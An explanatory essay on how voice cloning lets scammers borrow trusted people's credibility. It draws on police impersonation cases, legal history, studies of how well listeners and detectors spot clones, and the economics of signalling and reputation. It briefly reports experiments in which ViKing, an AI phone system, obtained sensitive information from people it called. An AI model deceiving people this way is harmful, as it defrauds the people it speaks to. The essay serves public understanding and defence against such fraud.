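# Borrowed and earned credibility when trusted voices can be cloned

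## What are earned and borrowed credibility, and what does cloning change?

Voice cloning software uses a short recording of a real person to turn any text into a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like that person. Listeners have long treated a familiar voice as a reason to believe a message, so a clone lets a stranger draw on trust that somebody else spent years building. Whether this makes trust easier to borrow than to earn depends on whose burdens are counted, and which ones.

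### The person, the likeness and the channel

In October 2026 a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail in the voice of Steve Moser, an officer in the county sheriff's office. Scammers trying to get residents to send money had cloned his voice with AI and were also using his photograph, as Cole (2026) reported in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*. Accounts differ on Moser's rank. Cole calls him the sheriff, Lindsay (2026) refers to a deputy in *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents*, and the web address of the local News 6 story that Cole drew on mentions a captain. Captain seems most likely, because the Florida Sheriffs Association's profile *Sheriff Chris Blackmon* shows that Blackmon is the sheriff, and he explained the fraud to News 6.

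Moser is the person in this case, with a career, colleagues and a history of dealings with the public. His likeness is the voice, face and manner by which an audience recognises him. The channel is the route by which the message arrived. Here it was a phone call that went to voicemail, but in other cases it might be an account, a website or an app. The scammers did not control Moser, but they copied his likeness and sent it through a channel that anyone with a phone can use.

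Scammers of this sort are impersonators who use another person's or organization's identity without permission to be believed. Some also fake the channel. In Boone County, Missouri, a parent's phone showed a daughter's contact name and number, and the parent heard what sounded like the daughter's voice describing a kidnapping at gunpoint before a second voice demanded money (Patton, 2026, *Boone County Sheriff's Office warns residents after AI swatting call*). Other scammers don't need a cloned voice. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida warned of callers who gave their names as "Captain Keith Bridges" and "Deputy Justin Blake" and demanded money over missed jury duty. Some of those calls appeared to come from the office's own main line.

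Wilson (2025), in *Scammers clone Wake County deputy's voice in sophisticated phone scam*, describes a voicemail left for a woman in Wake County, North Carolina, that used a former deputy's name and a voice like his. The scammers were also spoofing phone numbers, making a false number appear on the recipient's screen. The woman avoided both tricks by ignoring the number in the message and calling the sheriff's office herself.

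Earned credibility is belief that a speaker receives because of their own record of being right and honest. Building that record mostly takes time, care, and passing up chances to cheat. Borrowed credibility is belief that a message receives because it appears to come from, or be backed by, someone else who is trusted. If a resident returns Moser's call because he dealt fairly with her last year, he earned that credibility. If she returns a scammer's call because she thinks it came from Moser, the scammer has borrowed it.

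Credibility is often partly earned and partly borrowed. People believe a deputy on his first day, when he has no record with the public, because his office has one. Few Osceola residents can have known Moser's voice well, so the scammers were probably relying on his title for much of their credibility and on the voice to convince anyone who did know him.

### Borrowing before cloning

Borrowed credibility is far older than recorded sound, and most of it has been honest. In the nineteenth century, a traveller arriving in a town of strangers would present a letter of introduction, in which someone the recipient knew vouched for the traveller. Shannon Selin's *Letters of Introduction in the 19th Century* places the peak of the practice in the middle of the century, after canals, steamships and railways had led many more people to travel. In an American etiquette manual of 1879 that Selin quotes,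 James McCabe warned writers of such letters that "you pledge your own character for his, to a certain extent", and that the bearer's misconduct would lower them in the recipient's eyes.

A careful writer therefore gave reasons. In *Wythe to Franklin, 6 September 1777*, Wythe recommended a young Virginian, Thomas Shore, to Benjamin Franklin, citing his own acquaintance with Shore and the testimony of several respectable people. Less careful French acquaintances pressed Franklin, who was then in Paris, to recommend people they barely knew to his friends in America. He complained that because he had trusted such recommendations, "my own are out of credit". He responded with a *Model of a Letter of Recommendation* (1777) for a bearer about whom he admitted knowing nothing, "not even his name". Selin records that he used it more than once, hoping to stop the requests.

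Walter Scott had a more discreet remedy. In 1813 he told his brother Thomas to sign letters of introduction "T. Scott" when they were for anyone Thomas did not much care for. Scott would then limit his hospitality accordingly, while the bearer would have seen only an ordinary signature.

Advertisers pay for the kind of credibility that Scott and Franklin lent for free. Lothar Motschenbacher, a racing driver, made part of his living from commercial endorsements, and a company that paid him benefited from his standing with racing fans. A publisher does something similar when it hires a well-known actor's voice to narrate an audiobook. Both are licensed borrowing, in which the trusted person agrees to the use, sets the terms and can turn down the next request.

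R.J. Reynolds used Motschenbacher's car in a television commercial for cigarettes without his permission. The company had changed the car's number and his features were not visible, but some viewers still concluded that he was endorsing the cigarettes. Noonan (1988) recounts the episode in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, an American appeal court's decision about an imitated voice. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted the original singers of seventies hits for a series of commercials. Bette Midler's manager refused, so the agency hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. Many of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler.

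The agency had a licence for the song and none for the voice. The court held that sellers commit a wrong under Californian law when they deliberately imitate the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer in order to sell a product; it left other kinds of imitation alone. Noonan also put a value on what the agency had taken: "what the market would have paid" for Midler to sing the commercial in person. (He read the word "likeness" in a Californian statute as covering only a visual image. In everyday use it takes in the voice too.)

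Permission separates licensed borrowing from impersonation. Someone who agrees to lend their name has had the chance to vet the borrower and will suffer if the borrower behaves badly, so the agreement gives an audience some reason to trust the borrower. An impersonator gains the same trust without passing that check, and the person impersonated is harmed without having had a say. Permission doesn't guarantee truth, though. People who wanted to be rid of their relations willingly signed letters recommending them to Franklin.

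### What a recognised voice used to prove

Hedwig's case also illustrates how hard it used to be to copy a voice. The agency needed a trained singer who had worked with Midler for ten years. It asked her for a demo tape and played her the original before the session, all for one song. Ordinary people had no access to such an imitator, so for practical purposes a voice came only from its owner, and recognising it was very nearly the same as identifying the speaker. Noonan thought this too obvious to need evidence, writing that "a friend is at once known by a few words on the phone".

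American court rules contain the same assumption. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Authenticating or Identifying Evidence*, a party who offers a recording must show that it is what the party claims. The opinion of a witness who has heard the speaker before is enough, which is authentication by likeness. A separate provision lets a party authenticate a telephone conversation through the channel, by showing that someone called the number assigned at the time to a particular person or business. That provision covers only calls made to the assigned number, like the one the woman in Wake County made. It does not cover the number displayed on an incoming call, which is the number spoofers fake.

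Wexler, Barrington and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-Generated Voice Evidence Poses Dangers in Court* that the provision on voices is out of date. They say it arguably requires a judge to admit a recording if a listener identifies the voice, even if the other side has reliable forensic proof that it is fake. They would add the word "may" to give the judge a choice. They open with the case of Gary Schildhorn, who heard what sounded like his panicked son say that he had crashed a car and was in jail. A supposed lawyer then told Schildhorn how to pay a $9,000 bond. He was preparing the payment when his real son called.

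Economists call Schildhorn's difficulty hidden information, meaning that one party to a dealing knows something important that the other cannot see, in this case who was really on the line. People in his position look for a signal, an observable action or feature from which they can infer something they cannot see directly. A signal is reliable only if it is harder for the wrong people to produce than for the right ones. A voice used to meet that condition about as well as anything could, since its owner produced it without effort and almost no one else could produce it at all.

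Cloning makes a familiar voice much weaker evidence of who is calling. Suppose a listener starts out thinking a call is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and only one impostor in a hundred can imitate the voice. The genuine speaker always sounds right, so hearing the right voice multiplies the odds that the call is genuine by 100, and the listener can be about 99 per cent sure. Now suppose four impostors in five can imitate it, which is roughly how often listeners in an online test by Wexler and colleagues took a clone and the real speaker for the same person. The same voice now multiplies the odds by only 1.25, which leaves the listener 56 per cent sure, up from 50 per cent before hearing it. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) points out that many institutions designed their procedures when certain proofs, including a voice match, were informative because they were hard to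 fake.

Cloning a voice leaves the speaker's record unchanged, but people can no longer rely on the sound of the voice to tell whose record stands behind a message. Moser's career was the same the day after the voicemail as the day before. A reputation is what other people expect of someone based on such a record. It keeps people honest because a trusted seller or speaker earns a reputation premium, an extra return that repays the cost of building the reputation and that cheating would put at risk. An impersonator has no such return to lose. When residents find out that a call was false, the harm falls on Moser and his office, and the scammer can switch to another officer's name.

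### Three meanings of "cheaper"

"Cheaper" may refer to the cost of a copy, the cost per believed message, or the cost to everyone else. These can move in different directions. A copy may cost almost nothing while the cost per believed message rises, and a fraud may become cheaper to run while costing bystanders more.

It now takes little money or effort to clone a voice. Wexler and colleagues describe inexpensive commercial services that need as little as 30 seconds of speech. A phone call may be enough to collect it. Sergeant Kurt Steinberger of the Wake County Sheriff's Office told Wilson that scammers ring the office to record officers giving their names and ranks.

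The cost per believed message is what a sender spends divided by the number of messages that people act on. In an invented example, a scammer makes 1,000 calls at a dollar each, which covers phone numbers, the caller's time and research into names and addresses, and two people pay. If imitating the voice costs $500, each success costs $750. If imitation is free, each success costs $500, which is the lowest that cheaper cloning can make it, because only the calls are left to pay for. If the public then grows warier and only one person pays, a success costs $1,000, more than when imitation cost $500.

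There is reason to expect wariness to grow. When anyone can take up a trade at little cost, which economists call free entry, newcomers keep arriving as long as it is profitable, and their numbers reduce the profit. Ferrara expects the falling cost of fakes to enlarge the pool of capable attackers. More impersonators would mean more false calls and a public quicker to hang up, until the scams barely covered their expenses. Profits may not fall that far, because a parent who hears a daughter in danger is in no state to weigh probabilities, and a single success can bring in an enormous sum. Cole mentions a private bank that transferred $108 million after scammers cloned the managing partner of a law firm.

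False messages also burden people who neither sent nor believed them. Ferrara calls this an "epistemic tax", the added friction and expense of establishing who said what. Wilson's advice to hang up and ring the agency directly is sound, but it takes up the resident's time and that of whoever answers. The Pinellas office has told residents that it will never call, text or email them to request money over the telephone, so it has given up one use of the phone to make the fakes easier to spot.

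Genuine recordings also take more work to defend. EDRM's *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (2026) describes a case in which a litigant named Burnley disputed a recorded call, objecting that nobody had said where the company stored it or which employees had access to it. The court admitted the recording without a certificate of authentication. It relied on a sworn account that the company had recorded the call in the ordinary course of business and passed it on internally, and on two witnesses who testified that the copy was exact. Parties had to authenticate recordings long before anyone could clone a voice, so only part of this work is new.

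## How cheap and how convincing are cloned voices?

Ford's agency had to find a singer who had worked with Bette Midler for ten years to get a convincing copy of her voice. Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, earned $150 for a recording in which a clone of President Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary of January 2024. He made it with ElevenLabs, a service that sold instant voice cloning from $5 a month, as Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) recount in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. An estimated tens of thousands of voters received the recording as an automated call. Steven Kramer, the political consultant involved, later faced a $6 million fine, and the telephone company that carried the calls faced a $1 million fine.

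### How software copies a voice

In the 1990s, engineers synthesized speech by cutting a speaker's recordings into short units and joining them into new sentences. Each new voice needed its own database, and listeners could often hear the joins. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes how later systems do most of the work only once, by training a model on recordings of many people (more than 100,000 hours of speech for BASE TTS). The model learns what speakers have in common, such as how written words map onto sounds and how pitch and timing vary over a sentence.

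To clone a voice, a user supplies a short recording of it. A speaker encoder converts the recording into a list of numbers that represents the qualities of the voice. The trained model uses these numbers to predict how a given text would sound in that voice, and a vocoder turns the prediction into audio. A few seconds of speech can be enough because the model doesn't have to be retrained for each new voice.

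A related technique, voice conversion, starts with speech instead of text. The software separates a speaker's words and intonation from the sound of their voice, then rebuilds the speech in the target's voice. An impersonator can therefore speak with whatever hesitation or urgency the part requires, and the software changes only the timbre.

Live use of a cloned voice requires a short delay. Sun and colleagues still count delay among the open problems of voice conversion, while the newest text-based models are moving towards real time. Conversation with a synthetic voice is already practical. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) mentions Daisy, a talking agent that the telephone company O2 released to waste scammers' time. Fraudsters can use the same arrangement. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites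 experiments in which ViKing, a system that connects a language model and a speech synthesiser to the telephone network, obtained sensitive information from a substantial share of the people it called.

A cloned voice can sound perfectly human and still lose what was particular to the speaker, such as a creak at the end of a phrase or a regional vowel in an uncommon word. This happens because developers train the models to make their average error small, and a model can do that most easily by drifting towards the average speaker.

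### What a copy costs

Training accounts for nearly all of the expense, and the developer pays for it once. To clone another voice, the user pays a small fee and provides a sample. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people from each person's recorded answers to two prompts. Lavan and colleagues used about four minutes of speech per person. For *VIPBench*, a collection of listeners' judgments about voices, Tang and Groh (2026) made each clone from a single conversational recording, and the recordings averaged under 12 seconds.

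Cloning a voice now costs more in labour than in software. Lavan and colleagues listened to the service's output, regenerated any sentence with an audible fault, and cleaned up the sound with freely available tools. This takes perhaps a few minutes per sentence, and a forger who wants one good voicemail has to do it only once.

Some providers could make cloning harder by requiring proof that the speaker consents, but there is little evidence that such checks prevent unauthorized cloning. Carpenter used a commercial service to clone a sitting president's voice. With approval from their university's ethics board, Tang and Groh used the commercial service Cartesia to clone 100 public figures from interviews and podcasts on YouTube, and the procedure they describe did not require the public figures to take part. Even if a provider were strict, anyone could download open-source cloning models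 such as XTTS and CosyVoice 2 and run them without a provider. Barrington and colleagues make a similar argument about watermarks, inaudible marks that identify a recording as synthetic. They argue that unless every service adds watermarks, scammers will move to one that does not.

### Does it sound like this person?

A clone may fool a listener by sounding like a real person or by sounding like a particular person, and researchers test the two separately. A resident of Osceola County who has never spoken to Steve Moser will believe a voicemail supposedly from him if it sounds like a real man, but a parent has to believe that the voice is their own daughter's.

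In Barrington and colleagues' identity test, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person spoke in both. Nobody told them that some clips were synthetic. Tang and Groh asked 1,290 listeners the same question about public figures' voices. To pair different people, Barrington and colleagues used software to find each speaker's closest match among the others, while Tang and Groh matched speakers by gender, age bracket and accent group.

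| Second clip in the pair | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Another genuine recording of the speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A clone of the speaker | 83% | 59% |
| A genuine recording of someone similar | 11% | 26% |

The columns differ mainly because people sound different from one occasion to the next. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips for one research project, whereas Tang and Groh took their clips from separate interviews. In both columns, listeners gave a clone 83 to 86 per cent as many "same" answers as they gave a second genuine recording.

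A listener who starts at even odds and hears a match should be 90 per cent sure that the call is genuine on Barrington and colleagues' figures, and 73 per cent sure on Tang and Groh's. Those figures assume that an impostor would have a similar natural voice. If the impostor uses a clone, both fall to about 55 per cent. Strangers were never very good at matching voices, so they lose less to cloning than people who know the speaker well do.

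Most of this evidence concerns strangers. In 78 per cent of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener failed to pick the speaker's name from a list of four. For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, then asked 47 of these people and 47 strangers to rate the voices. The strangers tended to rate the clones above the recordings for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. People who knew the speaker rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same, and gave higher ratings the closer a clone seemed to the real voice. The clones' pull towards the average speaker may explain both results, since it brings voices nearer to what strangers generally like but further from what the speakers' friends remember.

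An average also understates what a determined forger can do, because someone who can make ten versions for almost nothing will send the most convincing one. About a quarter of Tang and Groh's clones sounded like someone else to most listeners, and another 16 per cent split listeners evenly.

### Does it sound real?

Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 people and asked whether each voice was real or generated. The listeners correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices. This was better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but they still mistook about two in five clones for real voices and about a third of the real voices for clones.

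Lavan and colleagues found an even smaller difference between real and cloned voices. In one experiment 50 listeners judged 40 real voices and 40 clones of them, each reading a sentence, and called 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real voices human, a difference small enough to be chance. In a repeat with 50 new listeners the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. Synthetic voices that copied nobody in particular were called human much less often, around 40 per cent of the time. The editing probably helped the clones, though, because the researchers removed breaths, background noise and hesitations from both sets of clips. A careful forger might do the same to a fake, but people don't normally edit genuine voicemails, so the real speakers may have sounded less real in the experiments than they would on the telephone.

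Convincing clones made listeners doubt genuine recordings. Listeners called 81 per cent of 40 genuine recordings human when they were mixed with less convincing invented voices, but 62 per cent when the same recordings were mixed with clones.

People may be growing more distrustful of real voices outside the laboratory too. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems and genuine sources, and compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Players caught fakes about as often as before (71.2 per cent, against 72.9), but their accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. Müller and Choong interpret this fall as growing distrust of real voices, though some of the genuine clips came from collections that did not exist in 2021, so harder material may account for part of it. Although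 the overall detection rate for fakes was steady, players caught only 61.3 per cent of those from commercial services, the kind an impersonator is most likely to use.

Listeners have some ability to tell synthetic voices from real ones, but not enough to rely on when their savings are at risk. In a preregistered study, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that listeners distinguished the two significantly better than chance. Accuracy was between 60 and 80 per cent in many earlier experiments, according to the survey in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). The headline of Queen Mary University of London's statement on experiments by Lavan and colleagues, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, is therefore too strong as a general rule.

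Lower scores than these need careful reading. Bhatti and colleagues played the openings of scam calls, 10 to 15 seconds long, to 22 people, who identified only 37.5 per cent correctly. The researchers counted "unsure" as a mistake, so the score doesn't show that listeners did worse than guessing. The machine voices were also stock ones, not clones of real people. Listeners took "um", pauses and small stumbles as signs of a human being, but the scripts contained them whether a person or a machine was reading. In another experiment, 47 listeners marked the passages of a recording that they thought were fake. In clips that were entirely synthetic, they marked just 8.3 per cent of the speech (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026, *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*). That figure probably exaggerates how well the clips passed as human, because marking a whole clip is a more drastic step than answering "fake".

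Practice helps a little. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after every clip, improved from 67 per cent accuracy in their first five rounds to 71 per cent after fifteen, and levelled off at around twenty rounds. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices, but listeners got no better at telling which voices were synthetic.

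Barrington and colleagues suspect that people would do worse in real life than in tests, which direct their whole attention to the voice. But a real call can give them reasons for suspicion that the tests leave out, such as a deputy asking for payment by gift card. The researchers also found some sign that longer and less scripted speech is easier to judge, and they suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. The follow-up that tested this had only 30 listeners, and the effects were not significant once they analysed length and spontaneity together.

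### Does a cloned voice win trust?

Sounding genuine is useful to a sender only if listeners act on what they hear. Schanke, Burtch and Ray tested this with money in *Digital Lyrebirds*, a set of experiments published in *Management Science*. Eyal Zamir (2024) describes the design in a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Each participant received $1.25 and could keep it or send all of it to a partner. A partner who received the money could keep $3.50 and leave the participant with nothing, or roll a die. If the die showed 1, the participant got nothing, and otherwise they got $3.50. A partner who rolled got $2.50 whatever the die showed. A participant could therefore expect to gain on average by sending the money only if they thought the chance that the partner would roll was better than three in seven, or about 43 per cent.

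Before choosing, participants heard a spoken message urging them to send the money. The researchers had cloned each participant's voice from a recording of them reading a consent statement over the telephone. Half of the participants heard the message in a clone of their own voice and half in a randomly chosen voice. Within each group, half believed the partner was another player and half knew it was an AI agent.

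Significantly more participants sent the money when the message came in their own voice. Knowing that the partner was an AI agent made no detectable difference to this effect. The effect arose at least partly because participants felt that the partner resembled them, and it was stronger when the audio was clearer.

The experiment shows that the sound of a voice can influence decisions about money even when listeners know that a machine is speaking. It does not show that a famous or familiar voice would do so. The bot used a clone of the listener's own voice, and people warm to those who resemble them. Trust in a newsreader or a daughter rests on memories of that person, and listeners had no such history with their partner in the game, so the experiment did not test borrowed credibility. Zamir also points out that participants were told only that they were dealing with a bot. They might have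 reacted differently if they had known it was imitating them.

*What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice* (Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a familiar voice, but its results are weak. The researchers gave an animated character the cloned voice of a lecturer, for 17 of the lecturer's students, and later the voices of two online content creators, for 65 of their followers. Participants rated the real person from memory and then rated the character, once with the familiar voice and once with an unknown one. If reputation carried over with the voice, the character's ratings should have been closer to the real person's when it used the familiar voice. Among the students, this happened for likability and agreeableness. Among the followers, it happened only for extraversion, one of eight traits, and trust did not carry over. With eight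 separate tests, a single result that strong would appear by chance about one time in three.

That is a fair test of whether a voice alone carries one person's reputation over to another, and it seems to carry hardly any. It doesn't show what happens when listeners believe they are hearing the person. Kuch and colleagues' participants could see a stiff animated figure and often remarked on how artificial it was. The impersonators in Osceola County wanted residents to think the caller was Moser himself, and no experiment described here measures how much money people hand over in that situation.

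### Can software catch what listeners miss?

Detection programs look for small irregularities left by speech synthesis. Müller and Choong ran their own detector alongside the players, and it classified 94.5 per cent of clips correctly. It was weaker on newer kinds of system, catching about 84 per cent of the fakes from models that generate speech piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. These scores come from laboratory tests on published collections of audio. Detectors generally do poorly on systems that were not in their training data, and new systems keep appearing. Sun and colleagues describe a comparison over several data sets in which several standard detectors mistook genuine speech for fake more often than people did, and missed some robotic-sounding clips that people noticed.

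Cloned voices are harder to detect over the telephone. A traditional line samples sound 8,000 times a second, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz, including much of the hiss in an "s" or an "f". Barrington and colleagues' listeners heard files with more than five times as many samples per second. Sun and colleagues regard slight faults in individual speech sounds as some of the most reliable clues to a fake, so a phone line removes part of the evidence before it reaches a detector. Short messages also leave less to examine. The fake Biden call lasted 40 seconds, but a fake plea from a relative in trouble may last five.

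Even an excellent detector would raise mostly false alarms if it checked every call, because so few calls are fake. Suppose one call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice and a detector correctly identifies 94.5 per cent of both cloned and genuine voices. Among 10,000 calls, it would catch about nine of the 10 clones but also flag about 550 of the 9,990 genuine calls. Only about one alarm in 60 would be correct, and people would soon learn to ignore the alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine call in 1,000.

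The same detector is far more useful on a call that is already suspect. If a voice asks for bail money and the listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance it is fake, an alarm raises that chance to 94.5 per cent. Without an alarm, the chance is still about one in seven for clones from newer systems, which the detector misses about 16 per cent of the time.

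## Why does credibility that cost something to earn persuade people?

Listeners and detection software both miss many cloned voices, so the harm a clone can do depends largely on how much people trust the speaker it copies. Economists explain this kind of trust by how hard it would be to deceive people and what a deceiver would lose. A speaker may have done something that a less able or less honest person would find too difficult or expensive, or may have a good reputation that one exposed lie would ruin.

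### Schooling as a signal

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. Low-ability workers produce 1 and high-ability workers produce 2, and the employer pays each applicant what it expects them to produce. A unit of schooling costs a low-ability worker 1 and a high-ability worker 0.5, counting time and effort as well as fees. Schooling does not make anyone more productive in this example, so it matters only as evidence of ability.

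Suppose the employer believes that applicants with at least 1.5 units of schooling produce 2 and that all others produce 1. A low-ability worker earns 1 without schooling. With it he would earn 2 but spend 1.5, leaving 0.5, so he doesn't enrol. A high-ability worker would spend only 0.75, leaving 1.25, so she enrols. The employer later finds that the educated workers do produce 2 and the others 1, so it has no reason to change its belief.

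Any requirement between 1 and 2 has the same effect. If the employer asks for y units, low-ability workers don't enrol if 2 − y is less than 1, so y must be more than 1. High-ability workers enrol if 2 − y/2 is more than 1, so y must be less than 2. A requirement of 0.8 would attract both groups, and one of 2.2 would attract neither.

Proof of this kind can leave even the people able to provide it worse off. If the two groups are the same size, an employer with no evidence would pay everyone 1.5. High-ability workers who signal always end up with less than that, because the schooling costs them more than 0.5. They can gain only if they are a minority. If they make up a quarter of the workforce, the employer would pay everyone 1.25 without evidence, while a requirement of 1.2 units of schooling leaves high-ability workers with 1.4.

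The employer can tell the groups apart because their costs differ, and the overall level of cost matters much less. If schooling became ten times cheaper for everyone, a unit would cost low-ability workers 0.1 and high-ability workers 0.05, and the employer could still separate them by requiring anything between 10 and 20 units. But if low-ability workers could also get a unit for 0.5, no requirement would work, because both groups would find the same levels worth reaching.

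When schooling takes no money or effort for either group, everyone gets as much as the employer asks for, and the employer goes back to paying everyone the same average wage. Applicants may still need the schooling, because an employer may assume the worst of anyone without it. Spence found that such a requirement can last even though it gives the employer no information. AI can now write job applications in seconds, so they too may be becoming a requirement that gives employers no information.

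Spence limited his model to people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation. He wrote that for them, the cost of signalling replaces the gains and losses that a reputation brings to more prominent people. A broadcaster or a sheriff's officer addresses the same public for years, and the public can judge them on the results.

### Why honest sellers need a premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest if no court will enforce its promises. They assumed that sellers care only about money, and that a buyer who gets poor goods immediately warns all the others, who never buy from that seller again. Even then, a seller who charges no more than the cost of making good products will cheat, because the future sales it would lose bring in no profit. To be trustworthy, a seller has to charge enough above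 cost that its future profits are worth more than what it would gain by cheating once.

Klein and Leffler call this premium "protection money" that buyers pay to get what they were promised. Buyers who understand this are wary of bargains, since a seller who charges a low price has little to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metal.

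Carl Shapiro worked out how large the premium must be. He derived a formula in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, and published the theory in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). In his model, each seller makes one item per period and chooses its quality, q, which costs c(q) to produce. Buyers cannot see the quality beforehand, so they expect whatever the seller supplied last time. The lowest quality allowed, q₀, costs c(q₀), and r is the interest rate per period.

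A seller with a reputation for quality q can charge the price p(q), supply the worst quality once and leave the market with a profit of p(q) − c(q₀). An honest seller earns p(q) − c(q) now and in every later period, which is worth (1 + r)/r times that amount today. Honesty pays if the honest income is worth at least as much as the single fraud, and rearranging that condition gives a minimum price:

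p(q) ≥ c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

Competition from newcomers sets a maximum. Buyers will pay someone without a record only c(q₀), so an honest newcomer loses c(q) − c(q₀) on the first sale and then earns p(q) − c(q) in each later period. If those later profits were worth more than the loss, more sellers would enter. That rules out any price above the same figure, so the price must equal it:

p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

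Newcomers have to start at the lowest price because, if they could charge more, others would enter the market, sell rubbish once and disappear. The premium that established sellers charge is therefore a return on the money they lost while building a reputation.

In an invented example, a critic publishes a restaurant guide every year. Visiting all the restaurants costs $100,000, rewriting their press releases costs $60,000, and readers discover the difference only over the following year. At 10 per cent interest, the guide must bring in at least $104,000 for honesty to be as profitable as skipping the visits. That is the cost of the visits plus a tenth of the $40,000 saved by skipping them. At $104,000, a critic who skips the visits makes $44,000 once. An honest critic makes $4,000 now and in each later year, which is also worth $44,000 today. A new critic's first guide sells for only $60,000,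 so the critic loses $40,000 and needs all of the later $4,000 a year to recover it.

The premium grows when cheating is hard to detect. If readers had only a one-in-five chance each year of noticing that the critic had skipped the visits, the premium under Shapiro's formula would be $20,000 instead of $4,000. The premium shrinks when a rule raises the lowest quality that anyone can sell, because there is less to gain from cheating.

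Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, reach the same price as Klein and Leffler with a shorter argument. Klein and Leffler expected competing sellers to spend all the profit from the premium on things like advertising and expensive shopfronts. Rasmusen and Perri object that nothing in the model makes this happen when all sellers have the same costs, because buyers stay with the sellers they already trust and a newcomer can't win them over even with a lower price. They also object that if buyers trusted nobody, an honest seller would find no customers, so buyers would never see evidence that their distrust was mistaken. Shapiro avoids this problem by letting newcomers sell cheaply until they have a record.

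Their other objection is that buyers must know a seller's costs to judge whether the premium is large enough. If the visits really cost $103,000, a critic would have to earn $107,300 for honesty to pay, so one earning $104,000 would do better to cheat. Rasmusen and Perri show that a seller who can do good work cheaply can prove it by spending visibly at the start, provided a seller of poor work could not recover the money before customers noticed. But few people know what it costs a speaker to be accurate, so a long record is probably more useful to them than a price.

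### A voice as a mark

A speaker invests years of accuracy and earns a premium in attention, income and, for an officer like Steve Moser, residents who return his calls. Exposure as a liar would destroy both the investment and the premium. The restaurant guide's arithmetic fits such cases only loosely, since residents don't pay Moser by the message and many people are honest on principle. The incentive to stay honest is also weaker for someone about to leave. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knew the date of a seller's last sale, no premium could keep the seller honest on that sale, and buyers would come to expect cheating on the earlier sales too.

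A familiar voice identifies the person whose record a listener should consult, but its sound is not part of this investment. A swindler speaks as easily as an honest officer, so speaking in one's own voice cannot separate them, just as schooling separates nobody when both groups can get it without effort or expense. The voice is like a maker's name on a product, which can be almost free to produce and still be essential. The entry on brand names in Econlib, an online economics library, describes what happened when the Soviet Union eliminated factory marks along with all other brand names. Buyers could no longer tell who had made an item, so every producer had an incentive to cut quality.

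A college certificate works the same way. The schooling is the costly signal, but an employer usually sees only a piece of paper that refers to it, which a forger can copy without attending a class.

Spence's distinction between signals, which people can choose to change, and indices, which they can't, helps explain why a voice used to be good evidence of who was speaking. He noted that a changeable feature becomes an index in practice if changing it costs more than it would bring in. His example was owning a house, which might impress a lender but is too expensive to buy for that purpose. A voice was much the same until cloning, because a good imitation cost more than most frauds could bring in.

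Suppose an impersonator puts the critic's name on a guide made from press releases, and the guide fools every reader for a year. The table shows the money involved for each kind of seller.

| | Loss while building the name | Profit on this year's guide | Value today of later guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest critic | $40,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Critic who cheats | $40,000 | $44,000 | Nothing |
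| Impersonator | None | $44,000, less the cost of the copy | Had nothing to lose |

At this price, the critic does equally well by being honest or by cheating, and a slightly higher price would make honesty the better choice. An impersonator, like a seller of counterfeit handbags, takes the premium without having paid for it or risking anything, so a higher price also makes impersonation more profitable. Where readers catch only one cheat in five, the price that keeps the critic honest is $120,000, and a year of impersonation brings in $60,000. A stolen name is therefore worth most on subjects where the audience cannot easily check what it hears, which are also the subjects where it most needs a trusted speaker.

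Shapiro did not consider impersonators, but his method can also be used to estimate the harm they do to the person they copy. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a fake will ruin the critic's reputation, however honest the critic has been. The critic's future income is then worth less, so the premium needed to make honesty profitable rises from $4,000 to about $8,900. If readers won't pay the extra, the critic has less reason to keep visiting restaurants. The harm can also spread to people the impersonator never copied. Klein and Leffler observe that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales. Similarly, residents who cannot tell which deputy's call was fake may stop answering calls from any deputy.

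### Discarding a name and stealing one

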